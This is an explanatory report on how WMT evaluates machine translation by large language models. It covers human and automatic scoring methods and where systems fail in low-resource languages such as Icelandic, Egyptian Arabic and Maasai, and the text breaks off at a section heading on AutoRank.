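# Where large language models fail at translation: low-resource languages, specialist and teaching texts, and gender, as measured at WMT

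## How machine translation is tested at WMT

Machine translation uses software to translate text from one human language into another. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and for most of that time translation systems did nothing else. Few companies build large language models (LLMs), the general text generators behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly for translation, yet LLMs now win most public comparisons of translation quality. Their remaining failures are concentrated in languages with little written text online; the vocabulary of law, medicine or sport; texts that teach or explain; and sentences where the target language requires a choice of gender that the source leaves open.

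Most of the evidence on these failures comes from the Conference on Machine Translation, known as WMT because it began as a workshop. Every year it sets tests, called shared tasks, in which many systems translate the same unseen texts. The meaning of a WMT score depends on who judges the translations and on how the organisers choose the texts and use the judges' marks.

### Two kinds of translation system

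An encoder-decoder system is a neural network built and trained only to translate. The encoder turns the source sentence into a series of numerical vectors. The decoder uses those vectors and the words it has already produced to generate the translation, one piece of a word at a time. These systems are trained on parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations. The standard example is NLLB ("No Language Left Behind"), which Meta released in 2022 for about 200 languages. Meta's researchers took pairs from existing translations, mined the web for sentences that mean the same thing in two languages, and made more pairs by machine-translating ordinary text. Users give NLLB a sentence and the codes of the source and target languages, but they can't add instructions or a glossary.

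An LLM translator is a large language model, general or fine-tuned, that translates when instructed. Developers first train it to predict the next word-piece in a huge body of mostly monolingual text, much of it English, which includes translations more or less by accident. They then train it to follow instructions, such as a request to translate a page into Korean. Many teams also fine-tune it on translations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes 23 entries that changed the weights of an existing model, three that trained small add-on modules, and eight that relied on prompts alone.

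An entry can also be a procedure built around a model. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompt an LLM to refine its own output repeatedly, which gives a pool of candidate translations. LLMs then compare the candidates in pairs, and the team submits the one with the most wins.

A low-resource language has little digital text to train on, and especially few translated sentence pairs. A language can be low-resource even if many people speak it. Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, has about 50 million speakers and Icelandic has fewer than half a million, but the Icelandic Wikipedia has several times as many articles. Icelanders go to school, read the news and deal with the state in Icelandic, while Bhojpuri speakers do much of that in Hindi. Similarly, most of Egypt's hundred million people speak Egyptian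 Arabic but write mainly in Modern Standard Arabic. The shortage of text limits both dedicated translation systems and LLMs, though an LLM may learn something from untranslated text in the language.

### The yearly test

WMT began in 2006. Its main event, now called the general translation task, tested systems on news articles for years. It has since added social media posts, speech, fiction and school exercises, and systems now translate whole paragraphs instead of single sentences. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, won nine of that year's 11 language pairs.

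In this blind test, developers receive the source texts and have a short time to return translations. WMT (2026) allowed two weeks, from 18 June to 2 July. The organisers look for recent material to lower the chance that a model was trained on it. For the 2025 test, they used news from February 2025, posts on the social network Mastodon from March and April, and a piece of amateur fiction that appeared online in April. The Japanese fiction was older and consisted of two stories from 1938 and 1942 that a digital archive had only recently put online. The organisers chose only texts originally written in the source language, because translated prose has features that distort the results.

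The organisers also chose difficult texts for 2025. For news, speech and social media, they used a model to predict from the source alone how well each document would be translated, and kept those with the worst predictions. The same system would therefore probably score higher on average text.

Professional agencies translate most of the test texts by hand. These human translations are called references, and several automatic scores compare a system's output with them. A reference is only one of many acceptable translations, and in 2025 judges often preferred a machine translation to the reference. For 2026, WMT planned to do without references in many language pairs and to encourage translators in the others to start from machine output. This saves money, but it could also make a reference's wording closer to that of the system that supplied the draft.

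Sixty systems took part in 2025. Research teams and companies submitted 36, and the organisers collected the other 24: 20 LLMs, NLLB, and three online translation services they did not name. They gave every LLM the same generic instruction, with no example translations, and asked for the whole document at once. If a model's output lost the paragraph breaks, they gave it one paragraph at a time instead. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents and the small Llama 3.1 8B 27%, so the models did not all have the same amount of context. The generic instruction may also have put models tuned for a particular translation prompt at a disadvantage.

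Entries fall into two tracks. A constrained system must have open weights and at most 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a network. Its developers may use a bigger model during development, for example to generate training data, but the final system must stay within the limit. The unconstrained track, which includes the commercial models, has neither restriction. WMT ranks constrained systems against each other and unconstrained systems against all entries.

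In 2026 WMT also attached instructions to the texts, asking for a formal or informal tone, the terms in a glossary, or valid output in a format such as HTML. Ignoring an instruction counted as a translation error. LLM translators are often given instructions like these, but a plain encoder-decoder system cannot process them.

Alongside the main texts, the organisers send out test suites, sets of texts that outside researchers design to probe one kind of difficulty. WMT (2026) explains in its call for suites that a serious flaw can stay "hidden in the average" when fluent and correct sentences surround it. The researchers submit their source texts, the organisers mix these into the common test set, and every developer translates the whole set. The researchers then get the translations back and evaluate them by whatever method they like. The six suites of 2025 added 72,449 segments (a segment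 is usually a paragraph or so) and covered legal and sporting terms, a writer's gender, grammar, and the spelling of Reddit posts. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a programme of the 2026 conference, lists eight more, including one on occupations and gender in Turkish and one on an LLM's refusals to translate. Because each suite has its own scoring method, percentages from different suites can't be compared.

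### How people score a translation

For most language pairs, WMT uses Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Error Span Annotation*. A judge reads the source next to the translation, with the surrounding paragraphs in view, and highlights every error in the translation. The judge marks each error as minor (clumsy style, grammar or word choice) or major (a serious change of meaning or a passage that is hard to read). A special tag marks omissions. After highlighting the errors, the judge scores the translation on a slider from 0 to 100. Under the guidelines, 0 means that nearly all meaning is lost, 33 that some meaning is kept but significant parts are missing, 66 that most of the meaning is kept with few grammar mistakes, and 100 that the translation is perfect. The highlights are meant to make the judge look closely before scoring, and no formula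 links them to the score.

A notice on the door of a German pharmacy might read: *Die Apotheke schließt heute schon um sechs. Bitte bringen Sie Ihr Rezept mit.* It tells customers that the pharmacy closes early today, at six, and that they should bring their prescription. Suppose a system translates it as "The pharmacy closes today already at six. Please bring your recipe." A judge would highlight "already" as a minor error, because the sentence is awkward but understandable. "Recipe" is a major error, because *Rezept* can mean either "recipe" or "prescription" and the customer would bring the wrong one. Since only half the notice keeps its meaning, the judge might give the translation 55. A second judge, who doesn't mark "already", might mark one major error and give 70. Both scores go into the system's average.

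Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the older method and takes more work. Specially trained judges highlight errors in the same way but also assign each one to a category, such as mistranslation or grammar. The score is a weighted sum of the errors instead of a slider rating. In a common version, a major error subtracts 5 points and a minor one subtracts 1, so the first judge's marks on the pharmacy notice would give −6 and the second's −5. If the same notice appeared twice in one segment, −6 would become −12 although the translation was no worse, which is one reason Kocmi and colleagues preferred the slider. WMT used MQM in 2025 for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese. Results for those pairs are negative numbers, with 0 as the best possible, and are not comparable with ESA scores.

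Kocmi and colleagues compared the newer method, ESA, with the older one, MQM, by having people re-score English-to-German translations from 2023, covering 12 systems and one human translation. ESA put 94.9% of the possible pairs in the same order as the original MQM campaign had. A new round of MQM matched the original equally often, but ESA took about a third less time. The new MQM judges marked 0.53 errors per segment and the original ones 3.37, although both groups used the same rules on the same translations. It seems that groups of judges can differ sixfold in how many errors they mark and still rank the systems in nearly the same order. The study covered only one language pair, and a well-resourced one.

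In 2025, WMT had every segment in the ESA pairs scored twice. All judges for a pair also scored the same fixed set of translations, which let the organisers measure agreement as a correlation. A value of 1 means that two judges' scores rise and fall together, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The 2025 findings by Kocmi and colleagues report 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, 0.85 for Bhojpuri, 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania. Even careful judges can have a low correlation if the translations are all about equally good or equally bad, because there is little difference for them to agree on. Still, with a correlation of 0.17 and only four judges, small gaps between the Maasai scores are not very reliable. Two pairs with Czech had only one judge each, so agreement could not be measured for them.

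Judges can score inconsistently and miss errors, as happened with Serbian. People write Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and WMT had asked for Cyrillic. A researcher who reviewed the judges' work found that they had marked every word as an error in some Latin-script segments, but had given those segments scores from 10 to 90. Elsewhere, they had left words that do not exist in Serbian unmarked.

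For 2026, WMT planned to show judges several translations of the same text side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Contrastive ESA* with professional translators, using English-to-Japanese output from the year before. Their slider moves in five-point steps and has fuller descriptions of each band. With three translations on the screen, the time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54, and the average gap between two judges' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17. That gap is still wide, so ranking systems requires averaging scores over hundreds of paragraphs. The layout also affected the scores. The human translation averaged 75.5 when shown alone and about 81 when shown with others. ESA scores from 2025 and 2026 are therefore on different scales, even for the same language pair.

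### From averages to ranks

A system's human score is the mean of its segment scores. A one-point difference between two means may be due to chance, so the organisers compare systems with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The test takes the difference between two systems' scores on each segment, ranks these differences by size, and checks whether the larger ones favour the same system more often than chance would explain. WMT counts a result as significant if two equally good systems would produce an imbalance that large less than 5% of the time.

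Each system then gets a range of ranks. The calculation starts from its place in the list and moves up until it meets a system that is significantly better, then down until it meets one that is significantly worse. Here is an invented case in which the test separates A from C and everything from D, but cannot separate A from B or B from C:

| System | Mean score | Rank range | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
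| A | 90 | 1–2 | first |
| B | 89 | 1–3 | first |
| C | 87 | 2–3 | first |
| D | 80 | 4–4 | second |

A cluster is a group of systems whose ranges do not overlap with those of any system outside it. A and C share a cluster here because B links them, even though A is significantly better than C. A system in the winning cluster is therefore not necessarily as good as the winner, and the ranges give more information than the clusters.

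### Automatic scores

Human judging is slow and costly, so developers depend on automatic scores from day to day. The simplest kind counts overlap with a reference. chrF looks at sequences of one to six characters, and chrF++ adds single words and pairs of neighbouring words. For each length, precision is the share of the output's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. With P and R as the averages over all lengths, the score is

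chrF = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

β is normally 2, which gives recall more weight than precision, so omissions cost more than additions. WMT multiplies the result by 100.

Suppose the reference is "cats" and the output is "cat". All three of the output's characters occur in the reference, and three of the reference's four occur in the output, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.75. For pairs of characters, the figures are 1 and 0.67, and for triples, 1 and 0.5. The output is too short to contain longer sequences, so they are left out of the averages. The whole words don't match, which adds a 0 to both the precision and recall averages. Average precision is then 0.75 and average recall is 0.48, which gives a chrF++ score of 52. The output "felines" would score only 4, because it shares one letter with the reference. The synonym scores far lower than the grammatical error because chrF++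 compares spelling, not meaning. However, chrF++ needs no training data and works for any language that has a reference.

A learned metric is a model trained to predict human quality scores. MetricX and XCOMET, both used at WMT in 2025, compare the output with the source and the reference, and can give credit for a synonym. Their accuracy depends on what their training covered, and a poor reference makes their scores less accurate. Quality estimation models predict scores from the source and the output alone, so they suit texts that have no reference translation. However, these models often aren't told which language the output should be in, so fluent text in the wrong language may score well. Source text copied into the output is easier to catch. When the organisers gave the quality estimation model CometKiwi untranslated source text in place of a translation, the text scored 0.23, compared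 with 0.55 for the human references.

In LLM-as-judge evaluation, evaluators prompt a general-purpose model to assess a translation, much as they ask a person to in ESA. WMT's 2025 prompt included no reference translation but named the target language, which guards against output in the wrong language. The model's assessment can be no better than its command of the target language. WMT used two LLMs, Command A and GPT-4.1. Command A, which its developers had not optimised for Icelandic, rated the Icelandic reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. Human judges ranked that same reference above every machine translation.

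In 2025, WMT combined five of these scores into one automatic ranking, AutoRank, for most language pairs and used it to decide which systems people would judge. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, it used chrF++ alone because nobody had established that the other scores work in those languages.

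## What human judges found when they ranked the systems

People judged translations for 16 language pairs in the 2025 general task, but did not judge all 60 systems. For each pair, the organisers selected the eight constrained systems with the best AutoRank, then added the best of the remaining systems, usually to reach a total of 18. Most human rankings therefore cover 18 systems and one human translation. A system missing from a ranking may have had too poor an AutoRank to be selected. Another 15 pairs, including English to Marathi and English to Kannada, received only automatic scores.

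### A harder test

On easy texts, strong systems all score near the top, and even many judges can barely separate them. Kocmi and colleagues therefore chose source texts by estimated difficulty, a method they call difficulty sampling. They estimated difficulty with sentinel-src-25, a version of the multilingual text model XLM-RoBERTa that predicts translation quality from the source text alone. They ran it on every paragraph, averaged the scores for each document and kept the documents with the lowest average predicted quality. They then read these documents and removed any that were garbled.

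For speech, they started with about 2,700 YouTube videos per source language and cut a 30- to 50-second clip from each. Difficulty sampling removed 90% of the clips, and a manual check removed about two thirds of the rest, leaving 62 in English. For English news, they collected only opinion pieces, because columnists tend to write in a more complex style than reporters. They didn't filter the fiction because there was too little to choose from.

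After the systems had returned their translations, the organisers made a second selection, keeping for judging only the half of the test set on which the translations differed most in chrF. A passage that every system translates the same way costs money to judge but doesn't help rank the systems. After both selections, about 190 segments per system remained in the ESA pairs.

Both steps probably widen the gaps between systems as well as lowering the scores. The difficulty estimate also doesn't account for the target language. Judges for Ukrainian and Maasai worked from the same pool of English texts, although a text that is hard to translate into one language may be easy to translate into another.

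Speech got the lowest scores in most language pairs and fiction the highest. In English to Russian, the top system averaged 94.8 on fiction and 77.0 on speech. Part of the gap arose because systems worked from speech recognition transcripts that contained errors, while the judges compared the translations with the original video. Fiction also did not go through the difficulty filter, and Kocmi and colleagues add that a method based on marking errors can give high scores to error-free prose that has lost the author's voice.

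### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human translations

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first or tied for first among the machines in 14 of the 16 language pairs. The exceptions were Egyptian Arabic, where it was third among the machines, and English to Chinese, where its rank range was 6 to 11. The winner in Chinese was Algharb, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 3, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

For fifteen of the language pairs, judges also scored a human translation, in the same way as the machine translations. Gemini equalled or beat it in ten. The human translation was better in Icelandic, Estonian, Egyptian Arabic, Japanese, and Japanese to Chinese. In Russian, the human translation finished 13 points behind Gemini, and nine systems had higher average scores.

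These results don't mean that Gemini translates better than a good translator with enough time. Different sponsors paid different agencies for different languages, so the human translations vary in quality. Kocmi and colleagues point out that these translations did not go through the checks that a published book or a sworn legal translation would, and that judges may have had their own stylistic preferences.

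Gemini had an advantage over some of its rivals because it ran with its reasoning mode on, generating long intermediate text before each answer. It produced 16.4 million tokens (word-pieces) for the main test and cost $251 to run, compared with 3.5 million tokens and $32 for GPT-4.1. The organisers had switched reasoning off for Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to avoid errors in collecting the output. Nobody measured how much the extra computation contributed to Gemini's lead.

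Small systems did well in some languages. The best constrained system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, is a fine-tuned version of Tencent's 7-billion-parameter Hunyuan model. It won its track in ten language pairs. Human judges ranked it clearly lower than it had ranked on automatic scores. For most source segments, at least one system produced a translation that scored 90 or more, but even the best system often scored below 90.

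### The weaker languages side by side

The scores below come from the 2025 ESA judgments, so they describe that year's models. They include Ukrainian as an example of a language in which every judged system did well.

| Target language (from English) | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | Lowest system judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 87.9 | 85.6 | 79.8 |
| Serbian (Cyrillic) | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 41.8 |
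| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 1.7 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 | 10.5 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 32.4 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 55.7 | 0.9 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | not judged | 7.7 | 0.5 |

Scores can be compared only within a row. Gemini scored 94.9 in Bhojpuri and 79.4 in Italian, but this does not mean that it translates better into Bhojpuri. The Italian judges were in-house employees of the AI company Cohere with experience in rating LLM output. The Bhojpuri judges came from a paid online crowd run by the company Toloka, as did those for Maasai, Serbian, Russian, Ukrainian and Egyptian Arabic. The Italian judges spent an average of 101 seconds on each segment, while the Ukrainian judges spent 23 seconds, or 0.3 seconds per source word. The competing systems also varied by language pair, and pairs that start from Czech or Japanese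 used different source texts.

The order of the systems within a language is safer evidence, as is their distance from the human translation, though a weak human translation would make that distance look small. Scores also varied far more in Icelandic, where they ranged from 10.5 to 77.6, than in Ukrainian, where all 18 machines judged scored between 79.8 and 90.3. Picking a model at random is therefore much riskier for Icelandic. UvA-MT, a fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter model, scored 86.4 in Ukrainian, one point below the human translation, and 30.6 in Icelandic, 57 points below. Even if the two groups of judges used the scale differently, that could hardly explain so large a change.

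Icelandic is also the clearest case of a human lead. The five judges were paid translators with between three and 25 years of experience, and their scores correlated at 0.69. They put the human translation ten points ahead of Gemini and almost 20 ahead of the next system, Erlendur. Erlendur is a procedure built around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with special prompts and a step in which the model edits its own draft. It scored 68.3, while the newer Claude 4, given only the generic instruction, scored 47.8. Because the models differ, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the procedure, but it suggests that a model like Claude 4 could score higher in Icelandic. The human translation also came first in Estonian, though the gaps were smaller. Gemini was four points behind it, GPT-4.1 eleven and Claude 4 thirty.

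Bhojpuri is an exception. It has far less digital text than Icelandic, yet Gemini beat the human translation, and two fine-tuned versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 came within two points of it. NLLB, an encoder-decoder system from 2022, scored 75.6 in Bhojpuri, compared with 24.1 in Icelandic. Its Bhojpuri score was statistically tied with that of DeepSeek-V3, a model about 200 times its size. This is probably partly because Bhojpuri is closely related to Hindi and uses the same script, so a model can apply much of what it learned from the far larger body of Hindi text. Icelandic has no close relative with that much text. The general task did not test this explanation.

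The Bhojpuri judges' correlation of 0.85 partly reflects how widely the systems varied in quality. Shy-hunyuan-MT, among the best systems in most other languages, scored 1.7 in Bhojpuri. Any two judges will agree that output that poor is worse than Gemini's, even if they disagree about the good translations.

### Output in the wrong language, variety or script

Many of the lowest scores have little to do with mistranslated words, because a system can translate the meaning correctly and write fluently but in the wrong language. Encoder-decoder systems such as NLLB receive the target language as a code, whereas an LLM has to infer it from the instruction. The LLM then has to keep to that language over several paragraphs, even though a more widely spoken related or neighbouring language is much more common in its training text.

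In 2025 the organisers ran fastText, a program that identifies languages, on all the output and flagged a system if more than 10% of its segments for a target language seemed to be in a different language. They flagged six systems for Marathi. Much of that output was mainly Hindi or a mixture of Marathi and Hindi. They flagged another six for Kannada, a language of southern India with its own script, because the output contained words in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. No one judged these two languages by hand, so we don't know how much the mixing would have lowered the ESA scores.

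The program flagged systems most often for Serbian (13 in Latin script and nine in Cyrillic), but most of these were false alarms. It mistook Serbian in Latin script for Croatian or Bosnian, which are very similar. When the organisers converted the same texts to Cyrillic, it recognised them as Serbian.

Command R 7B and EuroLLM-9B, two small open models, left large parts of the English source untranslated in their output, sometimes in the middle of correct text in the target language.

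#### Egyptian Arabic

Nine of the 18 systems judged in Egyptian Arabic scored below 5. According to Kocmi and colleagues, systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, where the task asked for Egyptian. Educated Egyptians can read Modern Standard Arabic without trouble, so a system that scored 3 may have conveyed the meaning and still failed the task. The three judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96, the highest of any language pair, which is consistent with their mainly judging whether the text was Egyptian at all.

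The scores also suggest that training a model for translation can make this failure worse. The Italian column in the following table is a check on each system's general ability.

| System | How its developers made it | Italian | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRB-MT | Gemma 3 12B with prompts only | 60.3 | 51.9 |
| UvA-MT | Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned for translation | 71.8 | 29.0 |
| GemTrans | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned for translation | 79.4 | 3.7 |
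| Command A | general model, generic instruction | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| CommandA-WMT | Command A, fine-tuned for translation | 75.5 | 34.6 |

In Italian, the fine-tuned systems rank above prompted versions of the same model or a smaller one from its family. In Egyptian Arabic the order is reversed, and GemTrans, which shares first place in Italian, scores almost nothing. The simplest explanation is that most translations into Arabic, and therefore most training examples, are in Standard Arabic, so fine-tuning made the systems more likely to write it. This is an inference from the scores, because the systems also differ in other ways and the findings don't report errors by system. GPT-4.1, which was not specially trained for the task, came within two points of the human translation.

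#### Serbian in two scripts

WMT asked for Serbian translations once in Cyrillic and once in Latin script, and a researcher counted the words in the wrong script. A Cyrillic text normally contains 1% or 2% Latin words, because web addresses and foreign brand names stay in Latin letters. Most large models were in this range. But when asked for Cyrillic, CUNI-SFT, an entry from Charles University in Prague, wrote 100% of its words in Latin letters, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 99.7%, and UvA-MT wrote 95.7%. Six other models of various sizes wrote between 66% and 86% of their words in Latin letters. When asked for Latin, two of the anonymous online services wrote 98% or more of their words in Cyrillic. The researcher thinks systems wrongly use Latin more often than Cyrillic because more Serbian text is available in Latin script.

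This is the least serious of these failures, because a short program can repair it. Every Cyrillic letter has a fixed Latin equivalent, but three Latin letter pairs (*lj*, *nj* and *dž*) usually stand for one Cyrillic letter and occasionally for two. The researcher also found no systematic difference in quality between the two versions of each system's output.

### What the Maasai scores can show

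In Maasai, Gemini scored 9.8, the human translation scored 9.6, Claude 4 scored 7.7, and every other system scored 6.0 or less. If the scores are right, a professional agency's translation conveyed almost nothing to native speakers, which would be surprising. The low scores could reflect bad machine output, a bad human translation, unreliable judging, or some combination of these.

Kocmi and colleagues report that systems often produced Swahili instead of Maasai. Many Maasai people also speak Swahili, but the two languages belong to different families, and a Swahili text doesn't count as a Maasai translation. This can explain why the machines scored so low, but not the score of the human translation.

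Perhaps the human translation was poor. The organisers had two LLMs rate the references for most languages, but not for Maasai or Bhojpuri. Or the translator may have done a decent job in a dialect or spelling that the judges did not accept. Either way, the problem would have affected the choice of systems, because AutoRank for Maasai consisted of chrF++ alone, which measures overlap with this same human translation. If the reference was unusual, the 18 systems sent to the judges, which did not include GPT-4.1, may have been the wrong ones.

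The judging of Maasai also has problems. The correlation between judges was 0.17, which is very low even allowing for how close together the scores are. The judges marked an average of 1.4 errors per segment, compared with 4.9 in Icelandic, where scores were far higher. Text that deserves less than 10 points should contain many errors. The judges may have marked whole passages as single errors, but the counts don't show whether they did. Aya Expanse 8B scored 6.0 and the larger Aya Expanse 32B scored 3.1, which would be surprising if the scores reflected how well the models translate into Maasai.

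Disagreement among the judges can explain why the order of the systems looks odd, but not why the human translation averaged only 9.6. If four judges had scored a good translation carelessly and independently, their high and low scores would have averaged out somewhere in the middle of the scale. So either the judges could not accept the translation or they shared a bias, such as the same misunderstanding of the instructions. They did not simply give marks out of ten, because the best average on fiction was 17.5.

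The scores indicate that none of the judged systems produced Maasai that these judges found usable, and some did not produce Maasai at all. How far each system fell short is unknown. The scores do not show that Gemini reached human level in Maasai, even though the statistical test places it above the human translation on a difference of 0.2 points. A new group of speakers could settle much of this by scoring the human translation again. At the original judges' pace, one person would need about three hours to score its 185 segments. Kocmi and colleagues report no such check, and the 2026 task does not include Maasai.

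### The second annotation of Serbian

The researcher who had found inconsistencies in the official Serbian judgments re-scored nine translations of 40 documents, ten from each type of text. The nine included the top systems, the human translation, one system from the middle of the table (GemTrans) and two that the judges might have marked down for using Latin script (UvA-MT and CUNI-SFT). The researcher highlighted errors and then gave a score from 0 to 100, as in ESA, but did not separate minor errors from major ones. The researcher also highlighted passages that departed from the source's wording but kept its meaning and sounded entirely natural. The last two columns of the table below give the share of words in each kind of highlight.

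| Translation | Official score, same documents | Second score | Words in errors | Words in idiomatic passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.3 | 87.4 | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Human | 86.8 | 86.9 | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 86.4 | 85.8 | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.8 | 82.8 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| GemTrans | 84.2 | 81.1 | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| ONLINE-B | 84.0 | 70.7 | 13.3% | 0.4% |
| UvA-MT | 81.7 | 64.8 | 14.7% | 1.2% |
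| Claude 4 | 85.9 | 63.2 | 15.2% | 0.3% |
| CUNI-SFT | 54.2 | 41.4 | 27.2% | 0.2% |

In the second annotation, GPT-4.1 fell from first place to fourth, and the human translation rose from third to second. Claude 4 changed the most, losing 23 points and dropping from fifth place to eighth. The official judges had apparently missed many errors by Claude 4 and by ONLINE-B, an online translation service. They had been harder on the human translation, marking 19% of its words as errors, compared with 8% in the second annotation.

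The second annotation only partly supports the suspicion that judges had underrated the two Latin-script systems. The official judges had marked 77% of UvA-MT's words and 81% of CUNI-SFT's as errors. In the second annotation, these shares fell to 15% and 27%, so most of the original marks were about the script. But CUNI-SFT scored even lower than before and stayed in last place, so its translations were weak. UvA-MT also lost points, but it moved up one place, past Claude 4, because Claude 4 lost more.

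GemTrans had more idiomatic passages than any other entry, including the human translation, but it also had a fair number of errors. Many were wrong word endings of a kind typical of translation systems before neural networks. GPT-4.1 was more correct and more literal. Readers could reasonably disagree about which system produced the better text, and a single score can hide these differences.

One person did the second annotation, on 40 documents, so it does not replace the official ranking. Kocmi and colleagues write that Gemini clearly surpasses the human translation in both evaluations. The error rates support that, but the half-point difference between their second scores does not, because both scores come from a single annotator. The second annotation is more useful for estimating how far official scores can be off. Four paid judges with a correlation of 0.57, about average for the 2025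 task, scored a well-known model some 20 points higher than a careful specialist did. Most of the other languages had no such check.

### The 2026 evaluation

The general task at the 2026 conference, held in Budapest on 28 and 29 October, covered 23 language pairs. WMT (2026) lists three new target languages with very little digital text: Ladin, from the Dolomites in northern Italy; Ligurian, from the coast around Genoa; and Northern Sámi, from the far north of Norway, Sweden and Finland. Other additions included Belarusian, Kazakh and Eastern Armenian. The task kept Icelandic, Estonian and Egyptian Arabic but dropped Bhojpuri, Serbian, Italian and Maasai, so nobody can compare results for those four languages from one year to the next. Partners included the Council for Ligurian Linguistic Heritage and the Ladin institute Micurà de Rü, which gave the organisers access to specialists in languages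 that a general translation agency might not cover.

Some teams entered unusual systems for the new languages. The programme published by Machine Translate lists a Northern Sámi system built from dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, an older technique that needs no translated sentences. Another team supplied an LLM with explicit linguistic knowledge. A team from Charles University entered a system specifically for Egyptian Arabic, and two other teams worked only on Belarusian.

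The organisers changed the evaluation in three ways that matter for weaker languages. They planned to have people judge every submitted system except obviously broken ones, so that an unreliable automatic score would no longer decide which systems reach the judges. To make this feasible, they use what they call dynamic sampling instead of a fixed quota. Judges also see several translations at once. Among the systems they collect themselves, the organisers now concentrate on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and include fewer commercial ones, except in a few language pairs with a larger selection. Other researchers can repeat tests on open models years later, which is impossible once a company withdraws a commercial model. But in many pairs the results will be less informative about the chatbots most people use.

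Tom Kocmi, the lead organiser, said in a reply on the task's mailing list that judges would see the same instructions on style and terminology as the systems, and that systems that don't support instructions could still compete (*Questions about WMT26 General MT and MT Test Suites*, 2026).

#### Judging translations side by side

The new evaluation uses contrastive ESA, which Zouhar and colleagues tested on Japanese before the task. They took 97 segments, each with nine machine translations and one human translation, and showed judges one to four versions per screen.

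Most of the time saved came from going from one version to two, which cut the average to 55 seconds per segment. A third version saved less than two seconds more, and a fourth raised the average to 59 seconds. The gap between two judges' scores was smallest with three versions, at 17 points, compared with 19 for two or four. The authors recommend three versions. Three is clearly better than one, but the margins of error for two, three and four overlap, so the choice among them may matter little.

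A separate, smaller trial compared the old and new guidelines, showing judges one translation at a time. Under the new guidelines, judges took about 10% longer, at 167 seconds per segment instead of 151, and the gap between them fell from 15.9 points to 13.4. Some of the improvement in consistency therefore came from clearer instructions rather than the side-by-side display.

Zouhar and colleagues tested whether a mediocre translation looks worse next to an excellent one by comparing the scores that the same translation received when shown alongside different translations. Its score fell by about half a point on average beside stronger translations, and by about 0.2 beside similar ones. Its position on the screen made almost no difference. The organisers can cancel out much of the effect of the surrounding translations by choosing at random which ones appear together.

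The trial also casts doubt on the official 2025 ranking for Japanese, where the human translation was alone in first place with 89.2, ahead of Gemini with 85.8. In the new trial it came third when judges saw three versions at once, with 81.3 against Gemini's 83.2, and fifth when they saw one at a time. The trial left out fiction and had different judges, either of which might explain the change. Still, a human lead of three points can evidently disappear when the judges and texts change, so the ten-point lead in Icelandic is a safer result.

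For languages like Egyptian Arabic, a new rule on output in the wrong language may matter more than the display. Under the new guidelines, judges must highlight the entire text, mark it as a major error and give it 0. The older ESA guidelines had no rule for this. The change should prevent a repeat of the erratic scores for Serbian in Latin script, provided the organisers also clarify whether the wrong script or variety counts as the wrong language, since the published guidelines mention neither.

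Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well for a language in which most output is poor. Zouhar and colleagues tested it on Japanese, where even the weakest of the ten translations averaged 58 or more. A judge of Ladin might see three bad translations and have nothing good to compare them with. Many pairs are also planned without human references, which adds to this difficulty. In Maasai, the human translation's low score revealed that something was wrong with the reference or the judging. Without it, Gemini's 9.8 would have looked like an ordinary score for a weak system.

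#### Newer models on the 2026 texts

In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a November report, Tencent's Hunyuan team tested late-2026 models on the WMT 2026 test set. LLMs scored the translations from 0 to 100, on a scale not comparable with ESA. GPT-6.1-Sol averaged 89.5, Claude Opus 5.5 89.2 and Gemini 4 Argon 87.1, all three with reasoning switched on. Tencent's own largest translation model scored 85.6 without reasoning, and the online service Microsoft Translator scored 66.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 92.6, but it was also one of the two models that did the judging. When an unrelated model judged, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max tied for first at 83.5, with GPT-6.1-Sol less than two points behind.

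Each of these figures is an average over 20 language pairs, so a model could fail in Icelandic or write the wrong kind of Arabic and still have a high average. In 2025, some systems did well in most languages but scored 3 in Egyptian Arabic. The three pairs Tencent's team left out were into Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sámi.

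## What automatic scores miss in low-resource languages

In 2025 AutoRank was the official result for every system that the judges didn't score, including all the systems in the 15 language pairs without human judging. In those pairs, there were no human scores to check AutoRank against. It was badly wrong in Egyptian Arabic, where the judges gave each of AutoRank's top four systems less than 5 points out of 100.

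### How AutoRank works

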